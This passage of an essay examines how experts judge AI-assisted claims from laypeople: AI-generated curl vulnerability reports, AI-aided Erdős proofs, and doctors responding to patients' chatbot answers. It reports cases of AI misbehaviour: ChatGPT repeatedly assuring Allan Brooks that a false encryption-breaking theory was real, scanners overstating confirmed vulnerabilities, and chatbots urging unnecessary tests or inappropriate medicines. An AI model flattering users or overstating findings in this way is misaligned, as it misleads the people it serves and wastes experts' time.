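Then the reports got better. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* and earlier posts that slop had practically gone by spring 2026, although almost every report now involved AI. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing, but better tools were probably the larger cause. The first accurate report that seemed to come from AI reached curl from a Google team in August 2025, while the rewards were still on offer. In September, a researcher using an AI code analyser sent a list of over 200 possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes. When Stenberg polled other projects in April, people from more than two dozen, including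 Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same change. He called the poll unscientific, and it doesn't show how many of those projects had also changed their rules.

Better reports did not reduce the curl team's work. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). A good report needs a fix, a search for when the flaw first appeared, and a public notice, while a bad one can just be closed. That month someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team checked them for several hours and agreed that one was a vulnerability.

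In July 2026 the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg thought this was possibly the team's best decision in a long while, and no known disaster followed. But in early October Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 flaws awaiting a fix, one of them so serious that curl brought its next release forward. The team had published only two others of that severity since 2021. Nothing suggests that the July pause delayed the report of this flaw, but a team that accepts no reports would miss one like it.

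The November figures come from 45 claimed vulnerabilities that an Anthropic scanning service sent in one email, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining one had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. By then the team had raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so the 11% that counted as vulnerabilities is lower than it would have been before. Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, and the scan's main error was calling ordinary bugs security problems.

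The team still has to check reports, but the main question has changed from whether the flaw exists, as in 2024, to whether it matters in practice, which takes more judgement. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) gives the example of a program that already needs full control of the computer to run. A report that this program can perform privileged actions would be true, but it wouldn't describe a vulnerability. Each low-impact report like this may still take hours or days to evaluate.

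### Asking the claimant for a demonstration

An expert with too many claims to check can shift some of the checking to the people who make them. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, requires every security report to include a *reproducer*, a way for developers to trigger the problem themselves. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* has a section on AI, proposed in a mailing list patch in May 2026, that tells reporters to test the reproducer first. If it doesn't work, or the AI tool can't produce one, the section says the report's validity "should be seriously questioned". *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the open-source security group OpenSSF, likewise says that patches and working demonstrations matter more than ever.

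Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 5 are valid, and each takes 2 hours to check. Checking them all takes 200 hours, or 40 hours per vulnerability found. If the project requires a working demonstration, and this removes 80 of the invalid reports and 1 of the valid ones, the team can check the remaining 19 in 38 hours. It finds 4 vulnerabilities, at 9.5 hours each.

The requirement saved the team 162 hours but made it miss one vulnerability, a trade-off that the fall in the average from 40 to 9.5 doesn't show. It is worthwhile if that vulnerability would have done less harm than the team can prevent with 162 hours of other work. That is almost certainly true of a typical minor flaw in curl, but it might not be true of the serious one in October.

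In this example, 80% of valid reports and about 16% of invalid ones pass the screen, so passing multiplies the odds that a report is valid by about 5. Other screens select for something other than truth. A declaration about AI use depends on the reporter's honesty. A fee, which several people suggested to Stenberg, depends on whether the reporter can pay, and he thought it would be hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. A working demonstration is hard to produce for a flaw that doesn't exist, and AI is making real flaws easier to demonstrate. Stenberg says producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and is now "just a prompt or two", so requiring one should turn away fewer honest people than it did two years ago. But a demonstration can't show whether a bug is a vulnerability. Many of the 45 scanner findings had proposed patches as well as reproducers,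 and most of them were still just bugs.

The team saves the 162 hours, but the harm from the miss falls on the software's users, who never saw the report and had no say in the rule. Several things can reduce that harm.

When maintainers decide how much to check a report of a software flaw, they can consider that somebody else may report the same flaw. The Linux kernel's documentation says that several researchers using AI regularly find the same bug at once, often on the same day. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues from this in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that reports are no longer as rare and valuable as they were. Maintainers can run the same models as the reporters, and the bottleneck is working out which findings are real. A project that turns away a valid report might therefore receive a better version soon afterwards.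 But attackers can run the models too, and could exploit the flaw before the second report arrives.

Experts can also let people contest a rejection. The curl team explains why it has rejected a report, and publishes every report once it has dealt with it, valid or not. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled minor vulnerabilities in public from the start, and anyone who thinks it has underrated a flaw can argue for a reassessment. It also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines. Brief explanations take less time to check, and they don't exclude anyone who has a real claim and can write a paragraph.

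A project can also check a random sample of the reports its screen rejects. Without that, nobody would know that the 81 rejected reports included a good one. Checking 8 of them takes 16 hours and has only about a one in ten chance of finding it, so it takes many months of sampling to estimate how often the screen rejects good reports.

A doctor's position is different because a missed diagnosis harms the patient, and nobody else will report the same case. A clinic that refuses to discuss AI answers unless patients bring a printed summary and a source could miss this woman's coeliac disease. A screen that suits a security team can therefore be much too strict for a clinic, even with the same numbers.

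### Mathematics, where a check can cost almost nothing

Some claims are hard to produce but easy to check. If someone says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, a calculator can confirm it in seconds, whether the claim came from a professor or a chatbot. Most mathematical claims are harder to check because they need a proof, and a long proof can take an expert weeks to read. *Proof assistants* such as Lean can check every step instead, if a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language.

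The more than 1,000 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős have become the main testing ground for amateurs with AI. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved one that had been open for 60 years, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) says he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem. Nature (2026) reports that the strategy surprised specialists, which earlier AI solutions had not. A mathematician who had ignored Price because he hadn't been to university would have missed a real result.

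Most successes before his were more modest. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved within months, mostly by finding solutions that mathematicians had already published. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the problems also vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones had never been seriously studied. So even a true claim to have solved an Erdős problem doesn't establish that the result is new or matters to anyone.

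A computer can check a formal proof, but it can't confirm that the statement it checked is the one the person claims to have proved. Lean's ordinary whole numbers don't go below zero, for example, so 3 minus 5 comes out as 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean, and a theorem about it may be true for a trivial reason. The expert should read the formal statement and every definition it relies on. She should also have Lean list the assumptions behind the proof, because a missing step or an added assumption will show up there. This may take half an hour for a proof thousands of lines long. She doesn't need to read the proof itself unless she wants to understand it.

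Sometimes the original problem is unclear too. When AI solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, Tao described the solution as in the spirit of the problem "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community". People had to decide what Erdős meant before they could judge whether the proof solved his problem.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, accepts only formal proofs because other ways of checking solutions to open problems produced both false positives and false negatives. An individual mathematician has a similar reason to ask for a formal proof. If the hobbyist's proof has one chance in 10,000 of being sound, and overlooking a sound proof would waste 10,000 hours of other people's work, the expected loss from ignoring it is one hour. That justifies spending half an hour on a Lean file, but not a week reading the proof. She can therefore ask everyone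 for a formal version, without judging who they are. Amateurs who can't write Lean can ask an AI system to do it, though some with sound proofs will fail, and their proofs will be overlooked.

The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, shows what can happen without such a check. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he had spent about three weeks that May talking to ChatGPT about a theory of numbers, and that it persuaded him he had made a discovery that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked it dozens of times whether this was real, and it reassured him each time. He wrote to warn security experts and government agencies, but almost nobody answered. He came to doubt the theory after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

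Emails from Price and Brooks would have looked much alike to an expert. Neither had advanced training, both had worked with ChatGPT, and Brooks was probably the more insistent. But Brooks's claim was even easier to test than Price's. An expert could have encrypted a short message, kept the key, and asked him to read it, which he could do only if his method worked. The message has to come from the expert, because ChatGPT could always report success on a test it had set. The test would have taken about five minutes, and the failure would have given Brooks evidence that didn't come from the chatbot.

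## Dismissing the claim too quickly

The experts who ignored Allan Brooks were right about the encryption, but an expert who ignores every such email will also ignore people like Liam Price. Most of what researchers know about this habit comes from studies of doctors whose patients bring them information from the internet.

### Doctors who feel challenged

*The impact of health information on the Internet on health care* (Murray et al., 2003) surveyed 1,050 US physicians, 85% of whom had had a patient bring internet information to a visit. The doctors said that accurate, relevant information helped and inaccurate information did harm. But the most consistent predictor of worse results was the doctor feeling that the patient was challenging their authority. Doctors who felt this had 14.9 times the odds of reporting a worse relationship with the patient (plausible range 5.5 to 40.5), 3.4 times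 the odds of reporting worse care, and 5.6 times the odds of reporting worse health outcomes.

An odds ratio of 14.9 doesn't mean that feeling challenged nearly always spoils the relationship. *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients* (Lu and Schulz, 2024), a review of 22 studies, reports that only 8% of the 406 doctors in this survey thought the patient's information had harmed the relationship, while 38% thought it had helped. It also reports that roughly a fifth of doctors felt challenged, in this survey and in others from South Korea and the Netherlands. If both figures hold for the same doctors, about 3% of those who didn't feel challenged reported harm, compared with 29% of those who did. Even at the top of the odds ratio's plausible range, only about 35% of the challenged doctors would have reported harm.

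The survey also can't show what caused what. It didn't ask the patients. The same doctor reported both the feeling and the damage, and a doctor who remembers a visit as unpleasant may decide afterwards that the patient was being confrontational.

Digital Health's *Cyber patients cause GPs anxiety* (2010) describes an interview study of 11 general practitioners in north central London, who "experienced considerable anxiety" when patients brought them information from the internet. They worried about its quality, the time it would take, and the challenge to their expertise. To cope, some played for time during the consultation, some drew on earlier consultations of the same kind, and some directed patients to websites they trusted. The researchers couldn't get interviews with any GP who admitted to strong negative views, so these 11 were probably calmer than average.

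Experts can also worry more about laypeople's research than their experience justifies. Hart, Henwood and Wyatt (2004), in *The Role of the Internet in Patient-Practitioner Relationships*, interviewed 10 British practitioners, one of whom said it "makes you feel quite stupid" when patients bring in internet research. Asked how many patients had done this, the practitioner said three.

Some of the irritation has causes other than wounded pride. Wangler and Jansky (2023), in *Online enquiries and health concerns*, surveyed 2,532 German GPs. Of these, 77% called health worries that start on the internet a major challenge in everyday practice, and 83% noted an effect on what patients expect, especially their demands for further tests. A doctor who has spent the morning explaining to four patients why they don't need a scan may be short with a fifth patient who does need one.

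Lu and Schulz sort doctors' responses into participative and defensive. A participative doctor goes through the information with the patient, admits the limits of her own knowledge and asks what prompted the search. A defensive doctor declines to discuss it or just calls the internet unreliable. The evidence for these strategies comes mostly from interviews, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

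Whether a doctor dismisses a claim depends partly on what the doctor thinks the patient is doing. Family doctors in Canada and practitioners in Norway welcomed patients who already had a diagnosis and wanted to understand it. They were much less happy with patients who had diagnosed themselves, because the doctors then had to defend their own view. This puts chatbot users at a disadvantage, because a chatbot tends to give a diagnosis to someone who wanted to understand a symptom. The doctor then hears a rival opinion, even though the patient may be just as curious as before.

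### The same reactions to AI answers

*Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) reports a survey of 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, conducted in January and February 2026. In the previous six months, two thirds of them (262) had seen a patient who used AI for health information. Among these doctors, 79.4% said such visits took longer and 65.7% said patients' use of AI made their decisions harder.

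About three quarters of these doctors said they discussed the AI's answer with the patient, but only 55.3% said they considered it. Perhaps a fifth, then, discussed the answer without considering it, or at least without saying that they did. A patient can't easily tell whether a doctor has weighed the suggestion and rejected it or is just being polite.

Older doctors were much more sceptical than younger ones. On a five-question score of attitudes to patients' use of AI, doctors under 30 averaged 17.8 and those 50 or over averaged 10.2. Doctors shared the survey on WhatsApp, LinkedIn and similar apps, so the overall percentages may not hold for Saudi doctors in general, but the age gap is large enough that it probably holds.

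Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 doctors and 6 staff who handle complaints in southern China for *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*. They list the basic knowledge that patients pick up from AI among the things that help a consultation, and the problems that digital information brings among those that hinder it.

Patients report a warmer reception than these accounts suggest. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults in November 2025 how their doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information about symptoms. The answers were:

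| Reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Collaborative or positive | 58.2% |
| Neutral or indifferent | 24.4% |
| Dismissive | 5.7% |
| Defensive | 2.7% |
| None of these | 9.0% |

Only 8.4% described a dismissive or defensive doctor, but this doesn't show that reflexive dismissal is rare, because the question assumed that respondents had discussed an AI answer with their doctor. Kirchberger recruited from a commercial web panel and required only that people be adults living in the United States, yet all 524 answered. The KFF polls suggest that at most about 17% of American adults had taken an AI answer about their physical health to a doctor, which would be about 90 people out of 524. People on a web panel probably use AI more than most, but it's hard to believe that all of them had done this, so some were presumably guessing how their doctor would react.

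The figure also omits everyone who used AI but didn't say so. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, 428 of the 519 people who had used AI before a visit (82.5%) said they had not told a physician. The researchers warn that this isn't a true rate of concealment, since they didn't confirm that everyone went on to see a doctor. *A mixed methods systematic review of the effects of patient online self-diagnosing* cites an earlier survey in which 81% had never shown their doctor what they found online.

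People who expect a bad reaction are among the most likely to stay silent, as the cancer patients in Antalya showed. Suppose half of all patients with an AI answer don't mention it, and 30% of them would have met a dismissive or defensive doctor if they had. If the survey's 8.4% holds for the other half, the share for all patients is about 19%, more than double the survey's figure. The 30% is a guess, but a survey of only those who spoke up can't rule it out.

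A doctor can even lower the recorded rate of dismissive reactions by being more hostile. In *Are Physicians Ready for Patients With Internet-Based Health Information?* (Ahmad et al., 2006), a Canadian family physician in a focus group said that most patients don't bring in information from the internet because they "know it's annoying to me when they do it". A survey of that doctor's patients might find no dismissive reactions at all.

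### Fricker's theory, and its use in medicine

Some of these doctors misjudge the claim without wronging the patient. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about cases where a listener misjudges a claim and also wrongs the speaker. She defines epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone "in their capacity as a knower". *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Crichton, Carel and Kidd, 2017) retells one of her examples of testimonial injustice. A white police officer stops a Black driver and asks whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says it is, but the officer doesn't believe him because of racial prejudice.

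The officer's belief is unjust because it comes from prejudice, not because it is false. If he had doubted the driver because the number plate matched a report of a stolen car, he would have made an honest mistake. Fricker thinks such prejudices usually affect listeners without their noticing, and tend to survive evidence against them.

She also describes *hermeneutical injustice*, which occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience because society has excluded them from developing those concepts. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women found it hard to explain what was happening to them at work and to be believed.

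In *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, the philosophers Kidd and Carel (2016) apply the theory to people with chronic physical illnesses. They argue that such patients face stereotypes such as "the moaner" and "the drama queen", and are assumed to be so frightened that they "cannot think straight". Short appointments make the problem worse. In a 1984 study they cite, doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds on average, and only 23% of 74 patients finished saying what was wrong. Kidd and Carel don't claim that ill people are always reliable, only that doctors too often judge their reliability by a stereotype.

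The philosopher Christopher Hookway distinguishes two kinds of prejudice, and the distinction fits AI-sourced claims well. *Informational prejudice* is assuming that someone has no useful facts to offer. *Participatory prejudice* is assuming that they can't tell what is relevant, and so ignoring their questions. A doctor who moves on without answering "Could this be coeliac disease?" hasn't disbelieved the patient, but has still denied her a part in working out what is wrong.

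Kidd and Carel also describe a slower harm. People who expect disbelief lose confidence in what they know and may eventually stop speaking up. If Kidd and Carel are right, some people keep quiet about using chatbots because they were dismissed before, sometimes over matters that had nothing to do with AI.

AI may also create a problem for patients that the theory didn't anticipate. Carel and Kidd have claimed elsewhere that doctors give less credence to patients who don't use medical language. A chatbot supplies that language, but a patient who then says "pleuritic pain" may sound as if she is reciting. If her doctor dismisses plain descriptions as vague and technical ones as ChatGPT's, she can't describe her symptoms in a way the doctor will believe.

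### Doubting the machine and doubting the person

A doctor who gives little weight to a weak AI answer does the patient no injustice. Doubting the patient is not always unjust either. Crichton and colleagues allow that a speaker may lack credibility for a good reason, such as a record of lying. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* adds that doctors need reliable generalisations about patients to diagnose anything. If a patient has mixed up his medicines on three previous visits, his doctor has a reason to check the bottle.

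The hard case is a doctor who doubts the patient but says she doubts the machine. In 2026, "You can't trust ChatGPT" is a more acceptable thing to say than "I don't trust people like you." The doctor may not know which she means, so it is more useful to look at what she does than at what she says.

A doctor's doubt about an AI's diagnosis may spread to things the patient noticed for herself. Suppose a woman says that bread makes her ill and that ChatGPT thinks it's coeliac disease. A doctor who writes "patient has been reading about coeliac disease" and leaves out her reaction to bread has doubted the woman's own account as well as ChatGPT's suggestion.

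A doctor's doubt may also depend on who is speaking. In the earlier example, an AI answer given after the patient had pressed her own idea had a likelihood ratio of about 5. A doctor judging only the AI system would use 5 for everyone, so if she uses 5 for a barrister and 1 for a cleaner who brings the same transcript, she is also judging the speaker. *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, a paper on chronic fatigue syndrome, defines testimonial injustice by the same comparison, based on whether the speaker would have been believed more without the stereotype.

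Suppose one patient tells a doctor that his sister, a nurse, wonders whether he has a clot in his leg, and another says ChatGPT raised the same possibility. Neither the sister nor ChatGPT has examined the patient. If the doctor orders a scan for the first patient and dismisses the second, she needs a reason to think the sister is the better judge. She may have one, because the sister may at least have seen the leg. But if the sister hasn't, the doctor is favoring the first patient for having a nurse in the family.

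People turn to AI for different reasons. Almalki and AlMubarak write that poor access to care in rural Saudi Arabia, and the stigma around some conditions, often lead patients to rely on the internet and AI. For someone two hours from a specialist, a chatbot may be the only second opinion available. A clinic that ignores all AI answers treats everyone alike and shows no prejudice in Fricker's sense, but its rule puts that patient at a far greater disadvantage than someone whose cousin is a doctor.

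Others turn to AI because doctors have disbelieved them before, as people with chronic fatigue syndrome, which has no confirming test, have often reported. Their AI answers need particular care, because an expert could dismiss or accept them too quickly. Simulated patients with a history of being disbelieved were the best at persuading the models to agree with them, so the answer may deserve less weight than usual if the transcript shows that the person pushed for it.

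If three doctors have each listened to a patient for two minutes and sent her home, their failure to find anything is very weak evidence against her claim. The next doctor should ask what they examined and count only that.

### Critics of the charge

Some psychiatrists think the idea of epistemic injustice does more harm than good in a clinic. Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, accept that it sometimes happens and that bias by race or gender is wrong. But they dispute the claim that psychiatrists commonly wrong patients by doubting them because of a diagnosis. They argue that a psychiatric illness, unlike race or gender, sometimes has a bearing on whether a person's report is true.

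They also argue that low belief in a patient's claim can be accurate. Suppose a patient in an emergency department denies having tried to kill himself, but his blood contains a nearly toxic level of a painkiller and there are marks around his neck. Taking him at his word would be a failure of care. Or suppose a newly admitted patient says he is Elon Musk's son. The doctors will probably doubt him, but they will then call relatives, read old records and speak to previous doctors, and if the claim is true, they will probably find out. On this view, belief "is something that evolves over time", and critics are wrong to judge it by the doctors' initial reaction.

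Kious and colleagues think that ordinary standards of good practice already condemn the bad cases. In one published example, doctors admitted a former nun against her will after she burned incense to keep demons away. Skilled psychiatrists should be able to tell an unusual religious belief from psychosis, so the doctors did their job badly. The new concept also has drawbacks. Doctors afraid of seeming unjust might act as if they believed everything, and patients might come to expect agreement, as some did when they demanded unproven treatments for COVID-19.

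Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, extend the criticism to the rest of medicine. They found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in any medical setting. The literature rests on individual cases, and later authors cite the first papers as if they had established the rate. The literature also has no criterion for deciding when an injustice has occurred. Some writers rely on an observer's account and others on the patient's, and nobody has said what to do when the two conflict.

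Nielsen and colleagues revisit the case that started the field. Carel watched a doctor stitch a woman's wounds after childbirth. When the woman said, "that really, really hurts", and asked about anaesthetic, the doctor replied that there was no need because he was nearly finished. Carel and Kidd took this as a failure to register her pain. But if only one stitch was left, an injection would have meant at least two more pinpricks, so the doctor may have believed her and explained himself badly.

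Fricker's supporters have replied in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists* (Kidd, Spencer and Harris, 2023) and on the blog of the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare project (2023), which answers Kious and colleagues directly. According to the blog, patients' reports of not being listened to are common "almost to the point of cliché" and have continued despite the professional standards that supposedly deal with them. The standards may even be part of the problem.

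The continuing complaints do show that the standards haven't solved something, but they don't establish prejudice, because a patient can also feel unheard by a doctor who is merely rushed. The missing measurements don't support the critics either, since an unmeasured problem could be rare or common.

Kious and colleagues are persuasive about first impressions. A doctor who first puts the chance of coeliac disease at 2%, and says so, has done nothing wrong. But their defence depends on her being able to revise that estimate, and they describe a hospital where staff have days to make telephone calls. In a ten-minute appointment, she often won't get the chance. If she orders the blood test despite her doubts, the result can still change her mind. If she ends the visit instead, nothing will correct her, so it matters much more that her doubt wasn't a prejudice.

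Researchers could make the measurement that Nielsen and colleagues want for AI-sourced claims by sending many doctors standardised patients with the same symptoms, varying the patient's apparent class or sex and whether the patient mentions a chatbot. Suppose doctors order the right test for 60% of well-spoken patients, and for 55% when those patients mention ChatGPT. That five-point drop would reflect doubt about the chatbot. If the figures for less well-spoken patients are 50% and 25%, doubt about the chatbot could explain about five points of that drop too. The other 20 points would reflect doubt about the patient that appears only when doctors can blame the chatbot. The ten-point gap between the groups when nobody mentions ChatGPT would be a separate problem.

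### The boy with the tethered cord

In September 2023 the website of the American television programme *Today* reported on a boy called Alex, who began to have pain at the age of four. Over three years he saw 17 doctors, who looked separately at his teeth, growth, gait and headaches, and none of them explained all his symptoms together. His mother, Courtney, then typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT line by line and added that he wouldn't sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested *tethered cord syndrome*, in which tissue fixes the spinal cord in place so that it stretches as the child grows. Courtney took the idea to a new neurosurgeon, who looked at the scan and confirmed it, and Alex had surgery.

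As reported, this case shows doctors missing a diagnosis, although people often cite it as an example of doctors dismissing AI. The 17 doctors hadn't heard ChatGPT's suggestion, and the first neurosurgeon to hear it took it seriously. That is a different failure from the refusal Nadav Mendelson met over his lung clot.

Courtney's case is enough to show that a parent with a chatbot can find what trained people have missed, and she used a model that is now more than three years old. Her case also shows the value of someone who sees every symptom, since each specialist had only part of the evidence, while she had all of it and a reason to keep going.

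But like any press case, hers can't show how often such suggestions are right. Suppose 10,000 parents of children with unexplained pain consult a chatbot, which suggests a rare spinal condition to 500 of them, and 5 of those 500 children have it. Reporters will write about those 5, and a neurosurgeon who has read the stories may expect the next parent to be right, even though the chance is 1%.

Even so, 1% may be enough to justify a second look. If all 500 children already have a scan, and a specialist needs ten minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 83 hours, or 17 hours for each child found. That is a very good use of a neurosurgeon's time. The calculation is quite different if the scans don't exist and a young child needs a general anaesthetic to lie still for one. Alex's neurosurgeon was right to look at evidence already in the file, and she could have justified doing so without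 having any opinion about ChatGPT.

### Ordinary reluctance to take advice

People generally underrate advice, so an expert can underrate an AI answer without feeling threatened or being prejudiced about the patient. The psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger tested this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimate, and let them revise their own. People gave their first answer more weight than the advice, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call *egocentric discounting*. In experiments of this kind, people typically move only 20% to 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate.

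People who move only 30% of the way toward an adviser's estimate lose little accuracy when the adviser is as accurate as they are. Suppose you and your adviser are each estimating the date of an event, you are each typically wrong by 20 years, and your errors are unrelated. Splitting the difference would reduce the typical error to about 14 years, and moving 30% of the way would reduce it to about 15. If the adviser is typically wrong by only 10 years, the best policy is to move 80% of the way, which gives a typical error of about 9 years. Moving 30% of the way gives an error of about 14. Doctors with this habit therefore lose more accuracy as AI systems improve.

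Yaniv's explanation is that we know the reasons for our own opinions but not for other people's. That would apply strongly to a doctor who hears only "ChatGPT says it's a clot", and much less to one who has read the transcript. It also makes some discounting reasonable, since the doctor has examined the patient and the AI system hasn't. However, guessing dates is very different from diagnosing a patient. Experts also sometimes make the opposite mistake and follow AI advice they should have rejected.

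Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they recover from a bad one. This may help explain why some doctors still judge chatbots by models that patients stopped using years ago.

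## Giving way too easily

People usually discount advice, but a patient who brings an AI answer also wants something, and agreeing with him in the room is often quicker than arguing. A doctor can therefore follow the AI's recommendation without believing it is right, and one consultation rarely shows whether she was persuaded or gave in. A large experiment can at least show how far doctors' decisions change when their patients have consulted a chatbot.

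### A month at a hospital in Sichuan

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran such an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, south-west China, between 2 June and 3 July 2025. Patients there book directly with a specialist and see them for about nine minutes. Their average age was 45, and 44% were farmers, so few were likely to be using AI already.

The researchers randomly picked 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients at the hospital during the experiment, then sent a chatbot link to a random half of the patients who booked online with those doctors, on average about a day before the visit. The other 62 doctors saw no patients with access, which let the researchers check whether meeting such patients changed a doctor's general habits. The main comparison covers the 117 doctors' 11,666 completed visits, 5,828 with access to the chatbot and 5,838 without.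 Nobody told the doctors about the experiment.

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Younger people, men and people with jobs used it more.

| What happened at the visit | Average rate | Change when patients got the link | Implied change for those who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any medicine prescribed | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
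| Antibiotics prescribed | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The last column is the change divided by the share who used the chatbot, so 4.6 divided by 0.171 gives 27. This assumes that the link had no effect on the 83% who never opened it. That may be wrong, because the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to prepare with the tool, which might lead someone to think harder about what to ask.

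The length of the conversations is another reason to be wary of the last column. The logs that Chen and colleagues analysed contain 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, so at least three quarters of the conversations were one message and one reply. It would be remarkable if a single reply stopped a prescription for one user in four. The middle column doesn't require a single reply to have so large an effect, and its figures for prescribing and testing hold up under several checks. The fall in return visits is only marginally significant, and not even that when the researchers allow for similarities between patients of the same doctor.

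### Which way the advice leaned

The two main changes match what the chatbot told people. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each reply by whether it recommended a test or treatment and whether it included any warning.

| Topic | Patient raised it | Chatbot raised it | Recommended with no caution | Any caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% of exchanges | 58.2% | 94.5% of mentions | 3.3% |
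| Medicines in general | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

Most patients had described symptoms and asked what caused them. The chatbot brought up tests and medicines, so a patient who asked his doctor for a scan may not have wanted one before using the chatbot.

The researchers then gave the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When these models mentioned a test, they recommended it without caution 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For medicines, the range was 10% to 56%.

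Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to legal liability. A developer whose chatbot recommends a harmful drug may face a lawsuit, while the patient or the insurer pays for an unnecessary test. They point out that models from different companies wouldn't differ so much if their caution about medicines simply reflected the medical evidence.

That argument shows that companies choose how strongly to caution, but it is weaker as an explanation of why they caution at all. A system can't examine the person it is talking to, who might buy the pills that afternoon, so there are good medical reasons for it to warn about the pills and suggest a test that a doctor would have to order anyway. Some of the spread also comes from how the answers were classified. GPT-4o's high rate, for example, is partly due to phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe", which counted as recommendations without caution.

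A chatbot's bias matters more to the doctor than the reason for it. If a chatbot recommends tests to nearly everybody, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change her mind. It would be unusual for a chatbot to recommend an antibiotic without a warning, so she should probably take more notice if one did.

The bias isn't the same in every system. UNSW (2025), an Australian university, describes 384 trials in which simulated patients with asthma or unstable angina consulted ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The chatbot recommended unnecessary lab tests in 91.9% of consultations, which fits the Sichuan logs, but also inappropriate medicines in 57.8%. A doctor can't assume that an AI answer errs towards caution about drugs unless she knows which system gave it and what the patient asked for.

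### Which doctors changed course

After the experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the doctors whether medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere is helpful. Among doctors who called it "very helpful", access to the chatbot cut prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. Among the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points, but the 0.7-point rise in testing was indistinguishable from zero.

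The difference probably arises because a patient can refuse a medicine on his own but needs a doctor to order a test. A patient who has read a warning about antibiotics can refuse them whatever the doctor thinks of chatbots. If she explains the risk and he still refuses, she hasn't given way on a medical question, because the choice was his. The testing figure is therefore the better measure of doctors giving way, and most of the movement came from doctors who like informed patients.

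The 9-point figure is probably too high. If these doctors' patients used the chatbot at the average rate, the figure would mean that more than half of the users had a test they would not otherwise have had. The doctors also answered the question after the experiment, so a good month with well-prepared patients might have made some of them more open. Still, the doctors least likely to dismiss a patient's claim were also the ones whose decisions followed the chatbot's tilt, which is awkward for anyone who thinks openness is simply the cure for dismissal.

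Doctors may instead have ordered the extra tests to protect themselves in case a better-informed, less deferential patient complained. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out, but they argue that defensive doctors would be among those who insist on their authority, and those doctors added few tests.

Patients without the chatbot got the same treatment from the 117 doctors as from the 62, and the gap between the two groups of doctors closed as soon as the experiment ended. If the 117 had concluded that they were prescribing too much, they should have prescribed less to everybody. The evidence suggests they were responding to the patient in front of them, though each saw only about nine chatbot users in a month, which is not much to learn from.

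### Better care or worse

Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether patients ended up better or worse off. They recorded what doctors ordered, which doesn't show whether the patient needed it.

Some of these changes may have improved care. Overprescribing is a well-documented problem in China, and antibiotics and traditional medicine are two of the categories that worry regulators most. Prescribing of both fell more among doctors who had prescribed more of them than their colleagues before the experiment. For traditional medicine, the drop was about 2.8 points among the heavier prescribers and 0.5 among the others. Some of the extra tests may also have found illnesses that a nine-minute visit would have missed.

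But even if no patient would have received both, the falls in those two categories account for only 3.7 points of the 4.6-point fall in overall prescribing. Prescribing of some other medicines probably fell too, and some patients may have needed them.

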